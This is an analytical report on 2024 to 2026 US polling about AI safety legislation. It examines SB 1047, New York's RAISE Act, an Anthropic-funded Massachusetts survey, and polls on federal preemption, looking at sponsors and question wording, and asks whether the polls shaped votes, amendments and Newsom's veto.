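When voters rank issues, AI comes well below the economy. On the day of the November 2026 midterm elections, PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reported that about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. If each voter named one issue, only about three in ten named anything else, including health care, immigration and AI. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) reports that the economy, health care and the Iran war led voters' priorities in Gallup's survey. Butler's *Economic issues are driving voter choice in 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that in July most voters wanted congressional candidates to talk about prices and other economic issues.

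Senior congressional staffers had much the same impression. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), they named the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in the midterms. Ninety-three percent included inflation and the cost of living, and 6 percent included AI or data centres, with hardly any difference between the parties. The survey measured what staffers believed in the spring, not what voters thought, but a poll would have to change such beliefs to put pressure on a legislator.

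It is harder to say whether AI matters more to voters now than in 2024, when AIPI conceded that it mattered less to them than other topics. Worry has grown on some measures. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents expected more harm than good in March 2026, up 11 points in a year, though the figure was 53 percent in September. Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* finds that more people saw AI as a risk to their quality of life in 2026 than in 2020. But Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI in June, against 50 percent a year earlier, a change small enough to be due to chance. People can also become more worried about AI without ranking it higher among issues, particularly if prices or a war worry them more.

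AI's political weight is clearest in polling on jobs and data centres. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found that 27 percent of workers worried about technology making their jobs obsolete, up 7 points in a year. Claims Journal reported that opposition to a new data centre in respondents' own communities rose from 65 percent in March to 72 percent in September. It also called AI a key issue in the midterms and said many candidates from both parties were campaigning against its expansion. After the election, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported big majorities against local data centres in the network's exit polls.

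AI has probably become somewhat more important in politics since the fight over SB 1047, but neither party has a clear advantage on it. Pew Research Center found in July that 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. A candidate of either party can appeal to voters angry about electricity bills by opposing a data centre, without taking a position on safety tests for frontier models.

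## Polls on later state and federal bills

After 2024, advocates commissioned similar polls on bills in New York, Massachusetts and Congress. The sponsors included trade associations, an AI company and a defeated congressional candidate's new organisation. Some questions were fairer than those on SB 1047, but several of the largest majorities still came from questions that described a bill without giving respondents any reason to oppose it.

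### New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act made New York the second state, after California, to regulate advanced AI models, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Beacon Research interviewed 1,002 registered voters online from 15 to 20 May 2025, while the bill was before the legislature. Shelter (2025) reported in *NEW POLL* that 84 percent supported the bill and 8 percent opposed it.

Shelter, who heads Beacon Research, published these results on 9 June, three days before the state senate passed the bill. The article is labelled "sponsored content", so somebody presumably paid to publish it, but it doesn't name the sponsor or the poll's client. Shelter has long polled for the campaign committee of New York's Assembly Democrats, and Alex Bores, one of the bill's two authors, was an Assembly Democrat. That doesn't show that the committee paid, and it remains unclear who did.

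Shelter also didn't print the question. The article's description of the bill, which may or may not be what respondents read, closely follows the one David Binder Research used for SB 1047 a year earlier.

| | Binder on SB 1047, May 2024 | Shelter on the RAISE Act, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Companies building the next generation of the most powerful AI systems | Companies developing the most advanced AI systems |
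| Main duty | Test for safety before release | Test for catastrophic risks before release |
| Examples of harm | Shutting down the power grid, creating biological weapons | Disrupting the power grid, automated crime |
| If tests find a danger | Add "reasonable safeguards" or answer to the Attorney General | Add "reasonable safeguards" or answer to the Attorney General |
| Argument against | None | None |
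| Support | 77% | 84% |

The two bills had a lot in common, but Shelter's description left out much of what was distinctive about New York's. Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, summarised it as requiring the largest companies to publish safety protocols and risk evaluations and to disclose serious incidents. It applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million on computing to train advanced models. Shelter's description didn't mention publication, incident reports or the spending threshold. The obvious explanation for the similar wording is that someone reused a description that had already produced a large majority. Binder's results were public, so this needn't mean that the same people paid for both polls.

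Some of Beacon's figures are also hard to reconcile. Support was 87 percent among Democrats, 82 percent among Republicans and 71 percent among unaffiliated voters. If Republicans were a fifth of the sample, Democrats would have to be about two-thirds of it, or about 60 percent with the most favourable rounding, for overall support to reach 84 percent. Democrats are just under half of New York's registered voters. Correcting the party mix would lower support only to about 82 percent, so this problem matters much less than the missing question.

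Shelter told legislators that voters would reward them for supporting the bill, because 64 percent of respondents said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported it and 4 percent said they would be less likely. In AIPI's July 2024 survey on SB 1047, only 38 percent said they would be more likely, but respondents could also answer that it would make no difference. Shelter doesn't say whether Beacon offered that answer.

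The petition *Ask Governor Hochul to sign the RAISE Act*, on The Petition Site, repeated one of Shelter's sentences word for word. It said that 84 percent of New Yorkers supported "the bill's goals", which describes the poll more accurately than Shelter's claim that they supported the RAISE Act.

### California's SB 53

No poll appears to have asked Californians about SB 53, the narrower bill that Wiener wrote after the veto and that became law in 2025. The closest is *California AI Compass* (2025), which Diffusion ran with the TechEquity Collaborative and two other partners to study the beliefs behind people's views of AI. It surveyed 1,400 Californians from 29 April to 8 May 2025. The survey had some link to the bill, since the California State Assembly lists TechEquity Action among SB 53's supporters, but its general findings on fairness and accountability don't measure support for SB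 53.

Two of SB 53's sponsors, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, had also sponsored SB 1047. Neither published a poll on SB 53, and it is unclear why.

### The Massachusetts poll paid for by Anthropic

In July 2026, three days before the Massachusetts Senate was scheduled to debate an economic development bill that included safety rules for large AI developers, the MassINC Polling Group published a survey of 1,264 registered voters. Anthropic paid for the survey. Andrew Doris, policy director of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that had co-sponsored SB 53, joined the panel at the release event, though his group did not commission the poll. Anthropic also sponsored the event, according to MassINC Polling Group's *How Massachusetts Sees AI* (2026).

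Anthropic had a position to promote, having given $20 million in February to a group that campaigns for AI regulation. It would have had to obey the proposed law, so it was not simply asking for lighter rules. But since it already faced similar rules in California and New York, another such law might have added little burden.

The full results are in MassINC Polling Group's *Anthropic AI Survey* (2026). The main question described a proposal that would make the largest AI companies assess catastrophic risks, publish safety plans, report serious incidents to the Attorney General and face penalties for noncompliance. It defined the risks as events such as biological or nuclear harm that could cause mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage. Seventy-five percent supported the proposal, 13 percent opposed it and 12 percent didn't know or didn't answer.

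That description is more specific than Binder's and covers reporting and penalties as well as safety. But it contains no opposing argument, and the questions before it may have increased support. In the published order, respondents had just considered how likely AI was to create serious risks "without regulations and legal safeguards", with chemical, biological and nuclear harm as examples.

The pollsters also asked how much people had heard about the effort to pass the rules, a question missing from the published SB 1047 polls. Only 13 percent had heard a great deal or a fair amount, while 81 percent had heard not very much or nothing. Since 88 percent then gave an opinion on the proposal, at least 75 percent of the sample did so without having heard a fair amount about it. The 75 percent support for the proposal is therefore mostly a reaction to the pollsters' description, as support for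 SB 1047 probably was.

Support for the nine individual rules ranged from 77 percent, for fines of up to $1 million per violation, to 91 percent, for a duty to report urgent dangers within 24 hours. GBH, a Boston broadcaster, reported average support of 56 percent, but the published results average about 86 percent. GBH may have mistakenly used the share who *strongly* supported the fines, which was 56 percent.

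The least popular idea in the survey that Anthropic and MassINC published was an innovation fund for research and for companies developing or using AI. Fifty percent of respondents supported it and 31 percent opposed it.

The sampling was strong. For *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models*, MassINC Polling Group drew names from the voter file and contacted people by live telephone call, text message and online. The margin of error was 3.7 points, including the effect of weighting. A simple random sample of 1,264 people, the same size as the survey, would have a margin of 2.8 points, so the design effect was about 1.8 and the survey was roughly as informative as a simple random sample of 700.

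### Whether Congress should override state laws

By 2025, the main dispute in Congress was over whether federal law should preempt, or override, state laws. On 22 May, the House passed a budget bill that would have banned states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate later rejected the ban. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, was leading a coalition of 77 organisations against the ban and commissioned a poll from Echelon Insights.

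Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 59 percent of 1,022 voters opposed putting the ban in the budget bill. Republicans opposed it by 50 to 31 percent. Among all voters, 81 percent agreed that AI was exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". That wording favors agreement, and the statement gave no reason for the ban. The 22-point difference gives some idea of how much the more loaded wording added, although the two items were not identical in substance.

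The Institute for Family Studies' *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025) reports a survey, conducted with YouGov, in which 57 percent of respondents opposed a plan to put preemption into a military spending bill and 19 percent supported it. Some may have objected mainly to putting an AI law in a military bill, so the result doesn't show that 57 percent opposed preemption itself.

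The technology industry published the opposite message in the same week. TechNet, a technology trade association, surveyed 1,978 registered voters from 22 to 24 November 2025 and found that 75 percent wanted a single national policy on AI development, according to its *National Tracking Poll* (2025). In June, Morning Consult had surveyed 2,065 registered voters for TechNet and found 76 percent support, according to TechNet's *New Poll*.

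TechNet's surveys were also slanted. In November, 69 percent said they would be concerned if adversaries like China were winning the AI race. Judging by the question numbers, respondents appear to have answered this before the question on a national policy, much as Bold Decision's respondents had read about jobs and investment before the question on SB 1047. In June, 69 percent agreed that a "patchwork" of state laws would entrench big developers and hurt small ones. Supporters of state laws would dispute that claim, and the word "patchwork" is itself a criticism of those laws.

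One question in AIPI's June 2026 survey helps to explain how both sides could find large majorities. Given three options, 20 percent of respondents said states should be allowed to set their own AI rules, 16 percent said states should not be allowed to regulate AI, and 50 percent said states should be allowed to regulate until Congress passed a law. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) adds the first and last groups and concludes that 70 percent want states to keep some authority. TechNet could just as easily add the last two and say that 66 percent accept national rules in the end. Both majorities include the same 50 percent, who seem to want states to act until Congress does.

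Leading the Future, a super PAC that the AI industry funds to support its preferred candidates, doesn't appear to have published a poll on these bills. Neither does Build American AI, which Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes as its issue-advertising offshoot. Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025) reports that on 24 November 2025 Build American AI's director, Nathan Leamer, nevertheless claimed "broad public demand" for a uniform national approach. TechNet's June survey could support that claim only if a "uniform" approach lets states keep regulating until Congress acts.

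Opponents of preemption also appealed to party loyalty. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive advocacy group, told respondents that Donald Trump and some Republicans were the main people proposing to stop states from regulating AI. It then asked how they would react if their Democratic member of Congress supported the bill. The question could be a useful message test for a campaign aimed at Democrats, but the answers would reflect opinions of both Trump and the bill.

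### Polling one legislator's district

In May 2026, the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, commissioned Public Policy Polling to survey voters in the districts of Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The two representatives were negotiating a federal AI bill that would override some state laws. Members of Congress can easily dismiss a national poll by saying that voters at home think differently, and the district surveys were meant to prevent that.

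The margin of error depends on how many people a pollster interviews and hardly at all on how many live in the area, so a survey of one district needs about as many interviews as an equally precise survey of the whole country. The Trahan poll had 637 respondents. Repeating it in all 435 House districts would take about 277,000 interviews, so advocates have to choose a few legislators who matter to a particular bill.

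Pollsters can instead combine many districts. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* reports that 81 percent of voters in toss-up House districts favoured regulatory guardrails on AI and 8 percent favoured no regulation. Combining districts is cheaper, but it gives no figure for any one member's district, and a sceptical legislator can still claim that theirs is an exception.

The Obernolte poll surveyed 866 likely primary voters on 14 and 15 May, 90 percent by text message and the rest by landline. Public Policy Polling's *California CD 23 Survey Results* (2026) shows that its wording heavily favoured the client. Respondents were told that Obernolte's legislation would "weaken or water down" California laws protecting people from AI's most dangerous harms, including biological weapons and massive loss of life. They were then asked whether Congress should weaken these laws or keep them.

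The question gave no reason for wanting a federal law, such as consistent rules across states, and didn't say what the bill would do. Tech Oversight Project later said in *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) that the bill would block state laws on the development of AI models. That description would have been more informative, and voters might well have opposed the bill anyway.

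Fifty-six percent wanted to keep the laws, 16 percent wanted to weaken them and 29 percent were not sure. That is a large undecided share for a question about keeping protection against mass death. The Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte's Constituents Oppose Congressman's Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) presented the 56 percent as opposed to "the Congressman's efforts". It also described the sample as likely voters but did not mention that it covered only primary voters.

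The poll also asked about a candidate who "voted to weaken potentially life-saving AI guardrails". Forty-three percent said this would make them less likely to vote for the candidate, 9 percent said more likely and 23 percent said it would make no difference. But 39 percent of the sample had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, and many of them would presumably have opposed Obernolte anyway. Estimating how many votes he stood to lose would require the answers of people who had planned to support him, which the published results don't list separately.

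Public Policy Polling surveyed Trahan's district on 19 and 20 May. The Tech Oversight Project's *Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Congresswoman’s Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reports that 63 percent opposed weakening laws on catastrophic risk and 58 percent would be less likely to support a candidate who favoured doing so. The group's director, Sacha Haworth, used the release to urge Trahan to "back away from negotiations". Asked about Trahan backing policies supported by technology executives who were funding Trump's ballroom and campaign, 51 percent had serious concerns, a fairly modest share for a question that linked a Democrat to Trump's donors.

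### AIPI's June 2026 poll

The AI Policy Institute's (AIPI's) questions improved more than anyone else's. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. One question was about a federal bill that would require safety tests before release. Respondents read that supporters thought it would prevent large-scale harm and that opponents thought it would slow innovation and give the government too much control. Seventy-one percent supported the bill and 13 percent opposed it. Another question was about the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which had a Republican and a Democratic sponsor. It included the warning that employees might leak company secrets, and 69 percent supported the bill while 14 percent opposed it. AIPI's 2024 wording had included an accusation that supporters were fear mongering, which was absent from both of these questions.

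In the result that made the news, 68 percent preferred a formal safety review for the most advanced models, while 20 percent preferred "light-touch oversight", in which the government would rely mostly on companies' own tests and step in mainly after problems occurred. The Miami Herald reported that 68 percent "would support" a formal review, although the question had asked which of the two approaches people preferred. The difference mattered little here, because when AIPI asked directly about a formal review and gave both sides' arguments, 65 percent supported it and 19 percent opposed it.

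The survey is most useful for showing how far the results moved with the question:

| What respondents were asked | Result |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, no opposing argument | Agree 86%, disagree 6% |
| Mandatory guardrails or no regulation | Guardrails 78%, no regulation 8% |
| Formal safety review or light-touch oversight | Review 68%, light touch 20% |
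| Government-led or company-led standards | Government 62%, companies 24% |
| Government safety testing, with arguments from both sides | Support 59%, oppose 23% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | Ban 63%, no regulation 17% |
| The same ban or mandatory guardrails | Ban 21%, guardrails 66% |

The two questions about a ban are the clearest example of how publishing one result alone could mislead. In the first, 63 percent of voters wanted to ban more powerful AI. Only 21 percent chose the ban when guardrails were available instead, so most of the 63 percent were rejecting the absence of regulation. Two of AIPI's questions about data centres showed a similar but smaller shift, as support for a local ban fell from 57 to 38 percent once the alternative included AI guardrails.

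AIPI reported this variation and wrote that the size of the majority "depends on the question", which it had not acknowledged in its 2024 releases. But the survey was not a split-sample experiment, so earlier questions could have influenced later answers.

### Polls before the midterms

Three more polls made the news between July and the November 2026 midterm elections. *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported in July that voters in political battlegrounds strongly favoured a federal AI agency and a government-designed safety test. It is unclear who commissioned the survey, so its results warrant caution until the client and full wording are known.

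It is clearer who commissioned the September poll. According to *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), it was a new organisation launched by Bores, who had lost a race for Congress after the AI industry targeted him. Democrats and Republicans agreed that the public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI, though setting the public against billionaires makes that answer likely. A less favourable result for the client was that AI came last among 13 issues that the 1,502 registered voters said they cared about.

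In October, Inquire, a Republican polling firm, surveyed 501 likely voters in Iowa and 504 in Ohio, two states with competitive Senate races. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*, notes that Inquire's memo doesn't say who paid for the poll. In both states, 67 percent wanted "reasonable" AI safety measures even if America was not always first in the global race. About a quarter preferred to put innovation first with fewer rules. The question mentioned a downside of safety measures, but "reasonable" measures sound better than most real bills, because people can disagree about whether a real bill is reasonable.

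More than seven in ten voters in each state said they would be more likely to back a Senate candidate who supported AI safety measures. Given the September ranking, this result mostly shows that voters like such candidates when a pollster raises the subject.

The table gives the main commissioned polls of 2025 and 2026, together with those whose payer is unknown.

| Fieldwork | Paid for by | Pollster | Respondents | Subject | Result |
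|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–20 May 2025 | Undisclosed | Beacon Research | 1,002 registered voters, New York | RAISE Act | 84% for, 8% against |
| Released 29 May 2025 | Common Sense Media | Echelon Insights | 1,022 voters, national | Ten-year ban on state AI laws | 59% against |
| 3–4 June 2025 | TechNet | Morning Consult | 2,065 registered voters, national | Single national AI policy | 76% for |
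| Released 21 November 2025 | Institute for Family Studies | YouGov | National | Preemption in a military spending bill | 19% for, 57% against |
| 22–24 November 2025 | TechNet | Not named here | 1,978 registered voters, national | Single national AI policy | 75% for |
| 14–15 May 2026 | Tech Oversight Project | Public Policy Polling | 866 likely primary voters, Obernolte's district | Weakening state laws on catastrophic AI risk | 16% for, 56% against |
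| 19–20 May 2026 | Tech Oversight Project | Public Policy Polling | 637 likely voters, Trahan's district | Weakening laws on catastrophic AI risk | 63% against |
| 10–11 June 2026 | AIPI | AIPI | 1,007 likely voters, national | Formal review or light-touch oversight | 68% to 20% |
| 23 June–1 July 2026 | Anthropic | MassINC Polling Group | 1,264 registered voters, Massachusetts | State safety rules for the largest AI companies | 75% for, 13% against |
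| September 2026 | Alex Bores's organisation | Not named here | 1,502 registered voters | Priorities and control of AI | AI last of 13 issues |
| 19–22 October 2026 | Undisclosed | Inquire | 501 likely voters in Iowa, 504 in Ohio | Safety measures or innovation first | 67% to 24%; 67% to 26% |

### ITIF's attack on Blue Rose Research

The most detailed published criticism of an AI poll in this period concerned a survey about jobs and the cost of living, not a safety bill. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people through online panels in March 2026. Besides objecting to the firm's aim of helping Democrats, ITIF made five specific charges:

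- **False choices.** One question set help for American workers, even at the expense of technology companies' profits, against incentives for those companies, even if they eliminated jobs. ITIF argued that technology can raise living standards for workers too.
- **Loaded language.** Respondents read about an economy "already rigged for the elite" in which technology would "further stack the deck". Blue Rose then reported 64 percent agreement.
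- **Mixing up causes.** The survey blended anxiety about prices with anxiety about AI, and treated a cost-of-living crisis as a settled fact although median wages had grown.
- **Selective emphasis.** The report led with the 69 percent who thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful, and gave less prominence to the near-even split between optimists (44 percent) and pessimists (41 percent).
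- **A false claim.** A test advertisement said that AI was projected to eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years, a figure ITIF said had no credible basis.

Blue Rose does not appear to have published a reply. The first two charges are persuasive, because the quoted wording makes one answer sound more decent than the other. They would apply equally to the Obernolte poll, which offered a choice between keeping and weakening protection from AI's most dangerous harms.

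The charge of selective emphasis is weaker, and ITIF was also selective in the numbers it cited. It called the 44 to 41 split "actual public sentiment" and dismissed the question on superintelligence as science fiction, but it didn't mention that 57 percent of the same respondents thought AI was moving too fast and 2 percent too slowly. That question was plainly worded and about the present, and Pew and AP-NORC found slightly larger majorities in random-sample surveys.

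The advertisement is a message test, which can show whether a claim wins votes even if the claim is false. But if the advertisement ran, voters would be choosing candidates based on an invented forecast.

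## What votes, amendments and vetoes show about the polls' influence

A poll that changed what officials did might leave a trace in the legislative record. The clearest trace would be a vote or an amendment that came after the poll's publication and matched what most respondents favoured, with an official citing public opinion as a reason and no better explanation, such as a concession to the companies that the bill would regulate. A legislator can act on a poll without mentioning it, so the lack of any mention doesn't rule out influence. But politicians like to say that voters agree with them, so a poll that mattered would probably be mentioned somewhere.

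When a poll comes out shortly before a decision and its sponsor gets the outcome it wanted, that is weak evidence that the poll had any influence. *Tech Industry Uses Push Poll to Stop California AI Bill* (Lovely, 2024) reports that CalChamber promoted its poll just before the legislature's final votes on SB 1047. Newsom vetoed the bill a month later, as the Chamber wanted, but there is no sign that he paid any attention to the poll.

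An outcome is strong evidence that the polls had influence only if it would have been unlikely without them. Suppose, for illustration, that the Assembly had a 95 percent chance of passing SB 1047 if the polls swayed its members and a 90 percent chance if they didn't. By Bayes' rule, passage multiplies the odds that the polls mattered by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which barely changes them. If Wiener had kept a popular provision that the whole industry wanted him to remove, that would have been stronger evidence because it would have been more surprising.

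### Votes before and after the polls

SB 1047 passed the Senate easily before anyone published a poll on it. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) records Senate committee votes of 9 to 0, 11 to 0, 7 to 0 and 5 to 0. The full Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 on 21 May, with seven members absent. David Binder Research was still interviewing voters that day, so its poll can't have affected the vote. At most, senators could have seen the 2023 survey on SB 294, an earlier and much vaguer proposal.

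The memo on the Binder poll has no publication date, so it is unclear exactly when the poll became public. AI Political Pulse called the poll recent in a July newsletter, and a number in the memo's web address appears to be a timestamp for 15 July. If the poll became public that day, two Assembly committees had also approved the bill by then.

The sponsors testified on 18 June, almost four weeks after the interviews ended. In CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), neither their testimony nor Wiener's opening statement mentions a poll, though the sponsors might have shown legislators the results privately beforehand. Wiener told the committee that respected AI researchers supported the bill, that it covered only the largest models, and that companies had already promised to do safety evaluations. Each of the two sponsors had two minutes,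 which was enough time to cite the figure of 77 percent support among voters. Either they didn't have the figure yet or they thought other arguments would work better on a committee.

| Date in 2024 | Vote or decision | Polls on SB 1047 already public |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April–16 May | Senate committees pass the bill without a vote against | None |
| 21 May | Senate, 32–1 | None |
| 18 June | Assembly privacy committee, 8–0 | None known |
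| 2 July | Assembly judiciary committee, 9–1 | None known |
| 15 August | Wiener amends the bill | Binder's and AIPI's first two |
| 28 August | Assembly, 48–16 | The same, plus AIPI's third and CalChamber's |
| 29 August | Senate, 30–9 | The same |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes the bill | The same, plus the September polls |

Opposition in the Senate grew after the polls came out, but support fell only slightly. Between May and August, no votes rose from 1 to 9 and yes votes fell from 32 to 30, although Wiener had softened the bill. The net increase of eight no votes coincided with six fewer absences. An absence has the same effect as a no vote because a bill in California needs a majority of all 40 senators, so the number of senators who withheld their support rose only from 8 to 10.

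The figures in the table come from *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (Bustamante, 2024). Wiener's press releases give slightly different totals for August, 49 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate. Legislators can sometimes add or change a vote after the count, which would explain both differences and would mean that one Assembly member moved from yes to no.

Supporters had published four polls by then, in which 59 to 77 percent of respondents favoured the bill, yet its support in the Senate still fell slightly. Support might have fallen further without the polls, because opponents were lobbying hard over the same months and had started well before the first poll. At the June hearing, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin said SB 1047 was "all we've been hearing about for the last six months", mentioned "a lot of opposition", and asked Wiener what harm there was in waiting.

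AI Political Pulse had predicted in July that opponents led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz would eventually lose, because regulating AI was popular and California's politics favoured it. The legislature did pass the bill, but the governor vetoed it. The bill's passage doesn't isolate the polls' influence, because legislators had other reasons to support it. The newsletter also pointed out that organised labour finances many legislators' campaigns and that AI companies employ few people in most districts. The state council of the Service Employees International Union backed the bill in June. A legislator from Fresno, for example, had good reasons to vote yes without reading any poll, and none of the published polls gave a figure for Fresno.

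### The amendments of 15 August

Wiener's amendments of 15 August are a much better test of the polls' influence than the votes, because AIPI had asked voters about five of the same subjects on 4 and 5 August. AIPI evidently published the results before the amendments, since its release describes Anthropic's requests as proposals and the bill in its earlier form. On all five subjects, Wiener moved away from the answer most respondents had given.

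| Subject | What AIPI's respondents preferred | What Wiener did |
|---|---|---|
| Strictness | 55% keep the bill as it was, 23% less strict | Made it less strict overall |
| Frontier Model Division | 56% keep, 16% remove | Removed it and gave three of its tasks to an existing agency |
| Enforcement | 69% before harm, 17% only afterwards | Limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk |
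| Whistleblowers | 69% broad protection, 17% narrower | Reduced the duties of developers' contractors |
| Safety protocols | 51% no redactions, 25% allow them | Required companies to publish their protocols but let them redact parts |

The defeat was less complete than the table suggests. The main source for the details is *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. According to Calvin, the Government Operations Agency took over the division's most important work: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. The Board of Frontier Models, which was to supervise the division, would instead oversee the agency's work and grow from five members to nine. Most people who wanted to keep the division probably cared more about state oversight than about a particular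 office, and much of that oversight survived.

Enforcement is harder to describe because the bill's remedies had different conditions. In the version that the Assembly's privacy committee analysed in June, the Attorney General could seek injunctions, damages and shutdown orders only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The analysis put no such limit on civil penalties, so the state could have fined a company for skipping a required test even if nothing had gone wrong. Wiener amended the bill again in July, but Calvin's list indicates that civil penalties remained possible without harm until 15 August, when Wiener required harm or imminent risk for them too.

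Other accounts described a bigger change. KQED's *California Blinks* (2024) reported that Wiener had eliminated the Attorney General's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, and Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, described the change similarly. Calvin had an interest in making the concessions look modest, but the final text supports his narrower description, since it allowed penalties for creating an imminent risk. A court could also still order a company to stop something that threatened irreparable injury. Wiener gave up fines for developers who broke the rules when no danger was close, which were a large part of what "enforcement before harm" would ordinarily mean.

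Wiener, Calvin and Bustamante didn't mention voters when they explained these changes. Wiener said the amendments had "addressed core concerns from industry leaders", though they did not include everything stakeholders wanted (Campus Technology, *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments*, 2024). Calvin credited conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers, and said the Frontier Model Division was dropped because of worries about "excessive institutional overhead". Bustamante attributed the amendments to industry advice.

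Six days later, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that it would probably be feasible for companies like itself to comply with the bill, "particularly after recent amendments", according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. Anthropic had asked for changes, the bill's author had made many of them, and Anthropic had then softened its position. A similar pattern involving the polls would suggest that they had been influential, but this one points to Anthropic's influence.

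The August amendments weren't all due to Anthropic either. Wiener had already promised in June, before AIPI had polled on the bill, to rework the enforcement provisions with the Assembly's judiciary committee. He had also agreed then to place CalCompute, the proposed public computing platform, in the state's university system, and the August amendments did so.

Wiener might have conceded more without AIPI's poll, since Anthropic did not get everything it asked for. But if the poll had limited his concessions, one would expect him to have protected the most popular provisions. Instead, his amendments went against the majority on enforcement and whistleblowers, the two questions with the biggest majorities. The only change that fits the polling is the removal of the Frontier Model Division, the least popular of eight provisions in AIPI's July survey. Even so, Wiener kept the public computing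 platform, which had polled only one point higher.

### Where the polls appear in the record

The privacy committee's June analysis is dozens of pages long and cites no poll. It cites an open letter from current and former OpenAI employees, a statement on extinction risk signed by leading researchers, federal guidelines, and letters from groups on both sides. It calls basic risk assessments "the bare minimum that Californians should expect" from the industry, but gives no evidence about Californians' actual expectations.

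The same document lets readers trace an argument's effect on the bill, which nobody can do for a poll. At the time, the bill exempted developers who could show, before training a model, that it would not have dangerous capabilities. CalChamber objected in a letter that nobody could test a model before it existed. The committee quoted the objection at length, agreed that the rule was confusing and removed the exemption. The change only partly favoured the Chamber, because every developer of a large enough model would then have to carry out risk assessments.

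Supporters began to cite public opinion once members had voted. In Senator Scott Wiener's release *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, Calvin said the vast majority of Californians supported the bill and "it's great to see lawmakers agree", but did not say that lawmakers had agreed because of the polls. The next release, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, added that polling had "repeatedly shown overwhelming, bipartisan support". When these two releases came out, supporters needed to persuade Newsom rather than legislators. Wiener's office repeated the sentence about polling after Newsom's veto.

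### Newsom's veto

Newsom objected mainly that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading, and worried about curtailing innovation. His veto message discusses protecting the public but doesn't mention polls or what the public wanted.

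Newsom's remarks in September, while he was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, don't mention polls either. At Dreamforce, a conference held by the software company Salesforce, he said he wanted regulation that "supports risk-taking, but not recklessness" and that the bill had "created its own weather system". In an interview quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, he called it one of those bills where "it depends on who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were. He was presumably half joking, but the remark would be odd if a large public majority had weighed heavily in his decision.

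The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* reported that Newsom also described standing backstage while two leaders in AI argued about whether to sign. The article described the public as one that "appears torn" and cited a Pew survey in which 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. It mentioned majority support for regulation only in a quotation from one of the sponsors. A major Californian newspaper still described the public as undecided after months of polls on SB 1047, which suggests that the results had not become common knowledge.

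Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, gave KQED an explanation for the veto that doesn't assume bad faith. Few people in Sacramento could predict how the bill would affect the AI industry, and many people in the industry said it was dangerous, so a veto may have seemed the safer choice. If Kousser is right, polls could not have helped much, because voters knew even less than the governor about the bill's technical effects.

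Kousser also thought that Newsom considered how people would judge the decision in five or ten years. AIPI appealed to a similar concern with its late August poll, warning that voters would blame Newsom if an AI catastrophe followed a veto. But this concern could also favour a veto if Newsom expected to be remembered for driving away the AI industry by signing the bill.

Supporters of the bill blamed the veto on money and personal connections. The newsletter Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* said Newsom had acted while "ignoring his constituents". It said that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant, as a lobbyist, and that the investor Ron Conway had reportedly lobbied hard against the bill. Alexander, citing anonymous supporters of the bill, wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Conway had given $200,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall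 and helped to organise the technology industry in support of that campaign.

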